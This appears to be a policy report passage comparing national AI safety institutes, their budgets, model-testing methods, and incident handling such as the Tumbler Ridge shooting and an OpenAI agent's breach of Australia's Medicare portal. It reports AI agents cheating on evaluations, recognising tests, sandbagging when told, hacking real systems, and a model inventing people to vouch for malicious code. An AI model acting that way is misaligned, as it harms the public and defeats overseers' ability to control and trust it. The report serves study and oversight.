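NIST is still publishing some work on AI. It lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a person do something they could not do alone, which is open for public comment until February 2027, and a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. It also lists entries on recent models from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Perhaps the restriction applies mainly to findings about American companies' models, and NIST can still publish guidance on methods. But a consumer regulator in Ohio or Oregon would need findings about the particular product in a complaint more than guidance on methods.

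The June order created a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government early access to a model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of access and to prepare for classified benchmarking. The White House finished the framework in August but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy is reasonable for questions that test whether a model can help build a nerve agent, because publishing them could help someone build one, but it is much harder to justify for the rules on who tests what.

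Congress could make the centre more stable. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says the bill's supporters also want to authorise funding for the centre. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename the centre or hand it to someone else, but one that mentions only security would also fix its narrow remit in law.

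### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada's institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. It shared the acronym CAISI with the American centre for more than a year, but its remit is broader. ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes the aim as helping governments understand and act on the risks of advanced AI, including impersonation and fraud with synthetic content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. This list covers both categories in Australia's division without separating them.

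A small office in the department handles policy and international work, and outsiders do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research funding organisation, pays academics to study questions they choose. The National Research Council, the government's main research agency, runs projects that the government chooses. A briefing for the minister, ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), counts 13 of these government projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. The academic projects include one on fake evidence entering the courts and another on AI models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects. The dialect project is a study of bias, which Britain had removed from its institute's focus earlier that year.

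A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then gave the institute a very different task. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. She got around the ban with a second account.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and spoke to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and to refer people in distress to local services. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, he also agreed to apply the company's new standards to previously flagged cases to see whether any should go to the police. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that Solomon said he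 would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office.

By 10 April the institute's job seemed to have changed. Solomon announced that it now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes his promise: "We will get accountability". No such report seems to have appeared publicly since.

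The move from the model to the protocols was sensible, because the model was not obviously at fault. OpenAI had noticed the conversations and closed the user's account. The failures came afterwards, when the company decided not to call the police and then did not stop her from opening a second account. A capability test would not have revealed these failures, because they lay in the procedures around a deployed system, and the people harmed may never have used it.

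An institute can help with parts of such a review. It can test how reliably the company's filters identify users who are planning violence, and how often they flag a novelist or a frightened teenager by mistake. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that OpenAI has said its new protocols would have led it to alert the police about the shooter's messages. An outside body could check that statement if it had both the protocols and the conversations. But experts in testing models have no special authority to decide how dangerous a private conversation must sound before a company passes it to the police, because that is a question about privacy and policing.

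Canada's institute also relied on other people's power. It has no power of its own over OpenAI, which opened its files to the institute after a minister said the company must protect children "or the hammer comes down". Eight deaths and a national outcry gave Solomon a great deal of influence. A slower harm, such as a few hundred people in different towns becoming dependent on a chatbot, would probably not have led the government to summon anyone to Ottawa.

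A bill the government introduced on 10 June 2026 would reduce this reliance on ministerial pressure. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, it would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce duties on social media and chatbot services. A chatbot provider would have to reduce the risk of its product communicating harmful content or behaving harmfully, and take emergency measures in a crisis. The commission could audit companies, order them to comply and penalise those that don't.

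Even so, the bill as the government describes it would leave gaps. It lists seven kinds of harmful content, and the one on self-harm covers only content that induces a child to harm themselves. The adult in the earlier example, whose chatbot strengthened his delusions, could be covered only by the vaguer duties on harmful behaviour and crises. His family might also have trouble complaining. The commission would take up users' complaints about sexual content involving children and intimate images shared without consent if a social media service had failed to respond properly, but the government's description mentions no similar route for complaints about a chatbot's conversation. The description also gives the institute no role, so the two bodies would have to work out for themselves how to share information.

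The commission would at least be examining the deployed product, which is the right thing to test. In an audit of chatbots, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a research group at McGill University in Montreal, found that ChatGPT's public app tested safer than the version that programmers connect to directly. The auditors could not tell why, because the app was also running a different model, and they concluded that a user's protection depends on the whole deployed product. A testing body that sees only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the product's safety.

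### Singapore, Japan and India

In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. Academics are used to publishing their methods, and a university is further from ministers and from enforcement than a branch of a department is. But Singapore also has an active media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which can order social media services to block harmful content. The regulator has developed its own testing tools for AI, so it has some technical knowledge without relying on the institute.

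Of the six bodies, Singapore's is probably the best placed by design to connect work on model-level risks with work on harms from deployed systems. Its guidance covers testing whole products, which are also what regulators receive complaints about, and this makes the exchange between the institute and the regulator easier. It is less clear that the connection works for mental health, because judging three months of private conversation is very different from blocking a harmful post.

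Japan set up its institute in February 2024 as a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute serves a group of ministries and agencies. It mainly produces evaluation guides, and in one from 2024 it tells companies to check for fairness and privacy as well as security. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, notes that Japan modelled its AI guidelines partly on the risk management framework that NIST wrote in the United States.

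A secretariat shared by several ministries has a good chance of getting a finding to the right one because the ministries already take part in its work. But each ministry can assume another will act, and the secretariat cannot make any of them take a case. For example, a chatbot that harms a user's health might concern the health ministry, the consumer agency or the ministry responsible for communications.

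India was still holding public consultations on an institute in October 2024, when Iyer wrote. The government announced one in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the IT ministry's programme for developing AI. The institute uses what the ministry calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre coordinates work at universities and other partner institutions. The partners' projects cover topics such as bias, deepfakes and tools for protecting privacy. India does not belong to the ten-member network, which is the main arrangement for comparing test methods.

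This model suits a country with many languages and many engineering colleges, because a partner in Chennai can study Tamil chatbots while one in Delhi works on deepfakes. It also means the risks India studies depend on which institutions apply and what they are good at. If none of them has psychiatrists, research on delusions or emotional dependency may not happen, even if nobody decides to exclude it.

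Iyer expected later institutes, especially in developing countries, to give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI. According to the IAPS study that Iyer discusses, overlap with existing bodies is not necessarily bad. For harms like these, wasting some money on two investigations of the same chatbot is a smaller problem than missing the harm because each agency left it to the other.

### What the budgets allow

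Money limits all of these bodies, some far more than others. AAP reported in June 2026 that Australia's institute had A$29.9 million over four years, Canada's had C$50 million over five years, and Britain's had about A$120 million a year. Canadian and Australian dollars are close enough in value for a rough comparison. Singapore's budget is about A$11 million a year, though that figure is less firm than the others. The last column below uses rounded populations of 28 million for Australia, 41 million for Canada, 6 million for Singapore and 70 million for the UK.

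| Country | Funding | Working | Per year | Per resident, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 29.9 ÷ 4 | A$7.5 million | A$0.27 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 50 ÷ 5 | C$10 million | C$0.24 |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | None needed | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| UK | About A$120 million a year | None needed | A$120 million | A$1.70 |

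Britain spends about 16 times as much as Australia on its AI safety institute. Per person, it spends about six times as much as Australia and about the same as Singapore. The total matters more than the amount per person, because testing a frontier model costs the same whatever a country's population.

The average also understates Australia's later budgets, because its institute had only A$3.5 million in its first financial year. That leaves A$26.4 million for the other three, or A$8.8 million a year. Canada's national strategy of June 2026 puts another C$50 million into expanding its institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that part of the purpose is to track emerging AI risks. If the new money is additional and also lasts five years, Canada's annual budget will double to C$20 million.

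If a specialist cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, Australia's average budget would pay for 30 people, with nothing left for computing, travel or outside studies. Britain's would pay for 480. Thirty people can do a lot, but they can't test every important model, advise a dozen regulators and watch for harm across a whole economy at once.

Tim Ayres, the Australian minister responsible, told the Senate that the institute was set up much like those in Britain and Canada, which are also inside government departments. The structure is similar, but the Australian institute has a sixteenth of Britain's money. It will have to leave out work that Britain can afford, and slow, expensive work is the easiest to leave out. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people worse, researchers might have to follow several hundred users for months, with clinicians on hand in case somebody becomes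 ill. They might then have to start again when the company changes the model behind the app. Testing whether a model can find software flaws requires no human participants and can take only days.

Small institutes can save money by sharing work. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to an international exercise on how models behave in different languages, and it leads the network's research on synthetic content with Australia. It also signed a $1 million partnership with the British institute on alignment research. Sharing works well for upstream risks because companies sell much the same models everywhere, so a weakness the British institute finds is likely to exist in the models sold in Canada too. It works less well for downstream harms, because how badly a chatbot hurts someone depends partly on whether they can see a doctor, who else they have to talk to and what local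 law requires of the company. Each country has to pay for its own research on those harms.

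## How an institute tests a frontier model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could break into computer systems and published the results. In May the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In July the two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Together, these three evaluations cover most of the steps from a finished model to a published score.

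| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The developer's consent | A copy of the model or a private connection to it | The developer, sometimes under pressure from its own government |
| Choice of risks | The institute's remit and earlier results | A list of tests | The institute, within limits that ministers set |
| Capability tests | The model with its safeguards reduced, a set of tasks and a computing budget | Success rates and a record of each attempt | The institute |
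| Safeguard tests | The model with its safeguards on, and specialists trying to get past them | A list of weak points | The institute, if the developer cooperates |
| Comparison | Scores of other models and estimates of how long an expert would need | A trend or a gap | The institute |
| Private report | Results and weak points | Changes to the model, or none | The developer |
| Publication | Whatever the institute can safely print | A public report, or silence | The institute and its government |

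### Getting hold of the model

When only the developer can run a model, an institute needs an access agreement to test it. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 cover testing before and after release. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, in classified facilities if necessary.

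Developers often give the institute a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. Anthropic calls this standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Otherwise, if the model refuses to attack a test network, the tester doesn't know whether it could have done so. The drawback is that the institute studies a version that ordinary customers never use.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI could therefore test it on cloud computers without an access agreement, but by then criminals could run it too.

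### Choosing the risks

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas in which AISI had tested models over two years: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. AISI has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage research on AI safety. It chooses these projects itself, within a remit that ministers narrowed in 2025.

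In the United States, the order of June 2026 gave the most sensitive choices to the National Security Agency. Its director sets a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, which determines the models the government asks to see early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch an error if the same official sets and applies the standard. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. This would take longer, but these centres already have the secure buildings and the staff.

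The evaluations that the two governments published in 2026 focus mainly on hacking. One reason is that hacking matters to national security. Another is probably that it is easy to score, because a model either gets into the system or doesn't. There is no equally clear way to tell whether a conversation has made somebody more dependent on a chatbot.

### Testing what the model can do

AISI tests a model's hacking ability in two ways. The first uses narrow tasks, sorted into four levels of difficulty, that each check a particular skill. In each task, the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. The second uses a cyber range, a whole simulated network where the model must link dozens of steps together as a real intruder would.

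AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos did very well on the narrow tasks, succeeding 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. At the two harder levels, AISI averaged results over five attempts and allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much computing it uses.

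AISI then tested Mythos on a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the attack in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

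Mythos failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office software, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial controls.

Neither range had human defenders or the defensive software that many companies use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, but plans to build ranges with active defences to test whether the model can attack them.

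### Testing the safeguards

In a safeguard test, the institute's specialists try to get past a model's refusals and filters to see whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, and they record where they succeed. A weakness that can be exploited for many kinds of request is much more serious than one that produces a single bad answer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could find such general weaknesses even in the best-defended systems.

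*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out simulated attacks.

Kimi was much less capable than the best American models. On a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it scored 32 per cent and never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on about 20 of the 41. On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and finished in one of its ten attempts.

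The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses the request. Someone looking only at the capability scores would conclude the opposite, so an institute needs to test both capability and safeguards.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the company hosted Kimi, and Kimi's overall cyber score is based only on the set of 41 flaws.

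Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. In October, AISI reported on a safeguard for models that work with proteins, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked well but might not survive retraining.

### Comparing one model with another

A score of 44 per cent means little without something to compare it with. CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exam and estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is

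p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI (2026) concluded from nine benchmarks in five fields that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only about two months old. Five of the nine results show how both could seem true:

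| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrites programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Solves abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacks test systems | 71% | 46% | 32% |

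DeepSeek is close to its rivals on the first two benchmarks, which are public, but far behind on the two that developers can't easily train for. CAISI also chose its full list before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. This is a strong argument for independent testing. The hacking figure is weaker evidence because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the 285 challenges.

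The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on what an institute measures. When AISI looked at hacking alone, it found that the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI also compares models with skilled people by estimating how long a person would need for the hardest tasks a model can finish. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Mythos then exceeded both trends.

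### Why a low score proves little

CAISI gave DeepSeek up to 1 million tokens for each hacking task, while AISI gave Mythos up to 50 million. The two institutes count tokens slightly differently, but the gap between these limits is large enough to matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million.

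AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so the 25-point gain in this example works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. The model would score about 10 per cent with 4 million tokens, 16 per cent with 8 million and 21 per cent with 16 million.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

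| Attempts | Chance of at least one success with 2 million tokens (p = 5%) | Chance of at least one success with 50 million tokens (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |

Suppose an institute tests the same model with each budget, making ten attempts each time. With the small budget, it has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and could then honestly report a score of zero. With the large budget, that chance is only 3 per cent.

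In AISI's tests, models do better when they can use more tokens. They completed about 8 per cent of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The study also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often at tasks that take a human about 14 hours.

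A single attempt is affordable even with a large token budget. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model, which even a small institute could afford. An attacker could afford repeated attempts too. At $10 an attempt and a 30 per cent success rate, each success would cost about $33, though in a real network the failures might alert somebody.

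Extra computing doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model advising a patient usually gets no such feedback.

A model can also score low because it refuses a task or because of faults in its use of tools. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both among 6,390 records of earlier tests. An automatic score could count either as a lack of ability. Mythos succeeded in three out of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

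AISI tests models at several budgets and publishes the full curve of results. It is also working out how to tell when a larger budget no longer changes the results, and how to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

### What the developer and the public learn

In its first two years, AISI tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A private report can include details that would help an attacker if they became public. The developer can use those details to retrain the model, strengthen a filter or delay the release, or it can do nothing. The American agreements refer to "voluntary product improvements".

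AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of what all this testing had found. It was still the latest edition in October 2026.

When the White House finished its unpublished testing framework, an official did not immediately say what the hacking tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Without knowing what the tests measure and what their budget is, an outsider could learn little from a model passing them.

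### Where the process breaks

**Access is voluntary.** In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official as explaining that this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a later model in the family that AISI had tested in April. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI could do little in the meantime, even though it was probably the best-funded institute of its kind. The rest of the testing process depends on permission that a foreign government can interrupt, which supports the case for a legal power to demand access.

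Testers have little time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. A week leaves little room for checking results, and checking has become more important because models cheat on tests.

AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks the rules of a task or takes a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the solution online. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not enough. AISI has people read the records of its published evaluations, with help from an automated monitor. It believes that no undetected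 cheating has inflated its published scores, but warns that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for these checks.

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and found that it could work out the institute's name and identify one of its staff. This shows that a model can recognise where it is, but not that it changes its behaviour as a result.

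Deliberate underperformance would be the most worrying change, because it could make a dangerous model look harmless. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the trends report found that models could do this when told to, but AISI had not seen them do it unprompted. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it.

A model might also make the opposite mistake and think the real world is part of the test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. In the worst case, Mythos 5, a successor to the model tested in April, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and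 invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of actual harm.

AISI could not say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. It has since tightened its control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a running test. It also turned the incident into a new test. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

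A developer may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. A test timed for the release comes too late to prevent any damage during that period. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected it to the open internet.

CAISI has tested unreleased models, and AISI has tried to get past the systems companies use to monitor models internally. Both kinds of testing depend on what a company chooses to show the institutes.

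**Models change after the test.** About a month after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real change because no model had finished that test before. The April result was therefore out of date by the middle of May. The institute can test again only if it knows that a new version exists and can get access to it.

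### What the tests leave out

In each of these hacking tests, the model works without a user on a task with a known solution until it succeeds or uses up its budget. This design is sensible for measuring hacking, but it leaves out most of what matters in a harmful conversation.

An institute's test leaves out the company's interface, along with any warning or helpline link the company has put there. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the developer's recommended settings but ran the model on its own set-up and did not test DeepSeek's app.

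The tests also lack memory, since each attempt is supposed to start afresh, while a chatbot's memory feature is designed to carry information over. During the July incident, some agents found and used instructions that another agent had left on a public website. AISI listed this among the four most significant events of the incident.

AISI runs very long sessions. An attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens, far more than most people will ever exchange with a chatbot. But the model is interacting with a simulated network rather than a person, so these sessions don't measure whether prolonged use makes people lonelier or stops them sleeping.

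AISI studies people in separate research. In April 2026 it reported that a model's tendency to agree with users depends partly on their phrasing. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot whether strangers could be sending someone coded messages, whereas the man in the earlier example would have told it that they were.

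## How harm from a deployed system reaches a regulator

An institute can choose when to test a frontier model, but a regulator usually has to wait until a deployed system causes harm. The first sign may be a complaint, a news report, a coroner's finding or a notice from the company. Someone then has to trace the harm to a cause, find the regulator with jurisdiction and secure a remedy. Someone also has to tell the people who test models what went wrong, or the next model may have the same fault.

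### From a signal to a remedy

| Step | Information needed | Who usually holds it | What a technical institute can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | What happened, to whom and with which product | The person harmed, their family or a coroner; sometimes only the developer | Recognising that several reports describe the same fault |
| Cause | The model version, hidden instructions, safeguards, settings and a record of what the user did | The developer, the firm that deployed the product and the user, each in part | Reproducing the fault and changing one part of the system at a time |
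| Jurisdiction | What the product does, how the company sold it and which laws apply | The company and the regulators | Explaining the product to a regulator without engineers |
| Remedy | Who controls the faulty part, and whether a repair works | The developer or the deploying firm | Testing the repair independently |
| Lesson | A description of the fault that others can test for | The regulator and the company, often in confidence | Turning the case into a test for new models |

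Reports of harm can take years to arrive. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent further deaths must write to whoever is able to take it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. Molly Russell, aged 14, died in November 2017 after social media platforms had shown her a lot of material about self-harm. The coroner wrote to Meta, Pinterest and others in October 2022, nearly five years later. An AI company might replace the model in its product many times in that period.

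Tracing the cause takes the most technical work. If a fault disappears when the investigator removes the product's hidden instructions, those instructions are probably involved. If it persists when the model runs on its own, the cause is more likely to be in training. If it appears only after weeks of conversations with one person, the investigator has to examine the memory feature and what the user wrote.

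A real fault can be hard to reproduce, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2 per cent of the people who ask a particular question. An investigator who asks it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of never seeing the fault (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times), and would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Every test has to use the same version the complainant used, and if the developer has withdrawn that version, only the developer can bring it back.

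Finding the right regulator depends on facts that a complaint rarely contains. A medical devices regulator needs to know what purpose the company sold the product for. A privacy regulator needs to know what personal data the product used, and an equality regulator needs to know whether it treated some groups worse than others. A family that complains may know none of this, and the firm that sold them the product may know only some of it.

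The firm legally at fault may be unable to repair the product. A bank that bought its chatbot from a supplier can add a filter or switch the chatbot off, but it can't retrain the model. What the regulator learns about the fault may well not reach a safety institute, because regulators often gather documents under laws that restrict who else may see them. A short technical description of the fault, without names or private conversations, would usually be enough for an institute to build a test.

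### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally and did not intend to release it, so it was not a deployed system in the ordinary sense and had no customers who could complain. A report had to come from OpenAI or from Services Australia, which runs the portal, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach.

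The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
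| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |
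| 28 September | OpenAI apologises | 101 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a review | 144 |

OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. By mid-August, it had found activity affecting four Australian public bodies, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

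OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell Services Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon now thinks it is better to give partial information early.

OpenAI's warning was inaccurate even though the company had waited for the facts. Waiting was a reasonable instinct, since a mistaken warning can send investigators in the wrong direction. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the agent had retrieved some.

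The government also lost time because OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours and agency staff then handled it as an ordinary report of a software flaw. The institute, whose job includes advising the government on this kind of behaviour, was not told for nine days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the official review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the government had designed and tested its processes for malicious attacks, and that they were not suited to recognising a novel incident in which nobody had intended harm.

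Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's voluntary email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it says the search for more incidents is costing over US$500,000 a day. No regulator could have carried out that search, because OpenAI holds the records. But because reporting was voluntary, OpenAI alone decided when to tell anyone, whom to tell and how much to say, and companies less worried about their reputation might have said nothing.

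The remedy so far has been mostly voluntary too. OpenAI apologised, restricted its research models' access to networks and expanded its monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident. It was unclear at first whether any law applied, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI described the breach as unintentional. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

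The review's 18 recommendations cover cooperation with AI companies, reporting and regulation, incident handling, and the government's own cyber security. The first is to collaborate on technical work and exchange staff with frontier developers. The second is to keep encouraging those companies to do research and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more influence over them.

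Three other recommendations bear directly on reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", to be reported within a fixed time. Recommendation 4 covers near misses as well as incidents and includes protection for companies that disclose them. This protection would be based on an existing Australian rule that limits how the government can use what a company tells its cyber security agencies about an attack. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider new criminal penalties, possibly including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

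Recommendations 4 and 8 could conflict. A developer's engineers will report a near miss more readily if the report can't be used as evidence against their employer. But a protection broad enough to reassure every company could also shelter one that had ignored warnings for months. A workable compromise would protect the contents of a prompt report but give no protection to a company that reported late or left things out. The government could still prosecute using evidence gathered in other ways.

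### A discriminatory decision

Unlike the Medicare breach, discrimination by an automated system may have no definite date or records from the victim's point of view. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, explains that people often don't know AI has played a part in a decision about them. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

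Suppose a warehouse company buys software of the second kind, and it flags 4 per cent of white workers and 9 per cent of Black workers. A Black worker who gets a warning knows only that her manager has accused her of working too slowly. She can't see her own score or anyone else's, so she may have no reason to suspect discrimination, let alone complain about it.

Her employer might not see it either. With 100 workers in each group, it would expect about four flags among the white workers and nine among the Black workers. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the software treated both groups alike. The supplier might have 100 customers of this size. Across 10,000 workers in each group, the same rates would produce 400 and 900 flags, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The supplier could detect the problem much more easily, if it collects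 the results and knows the workers' ethnicity, which it may not.

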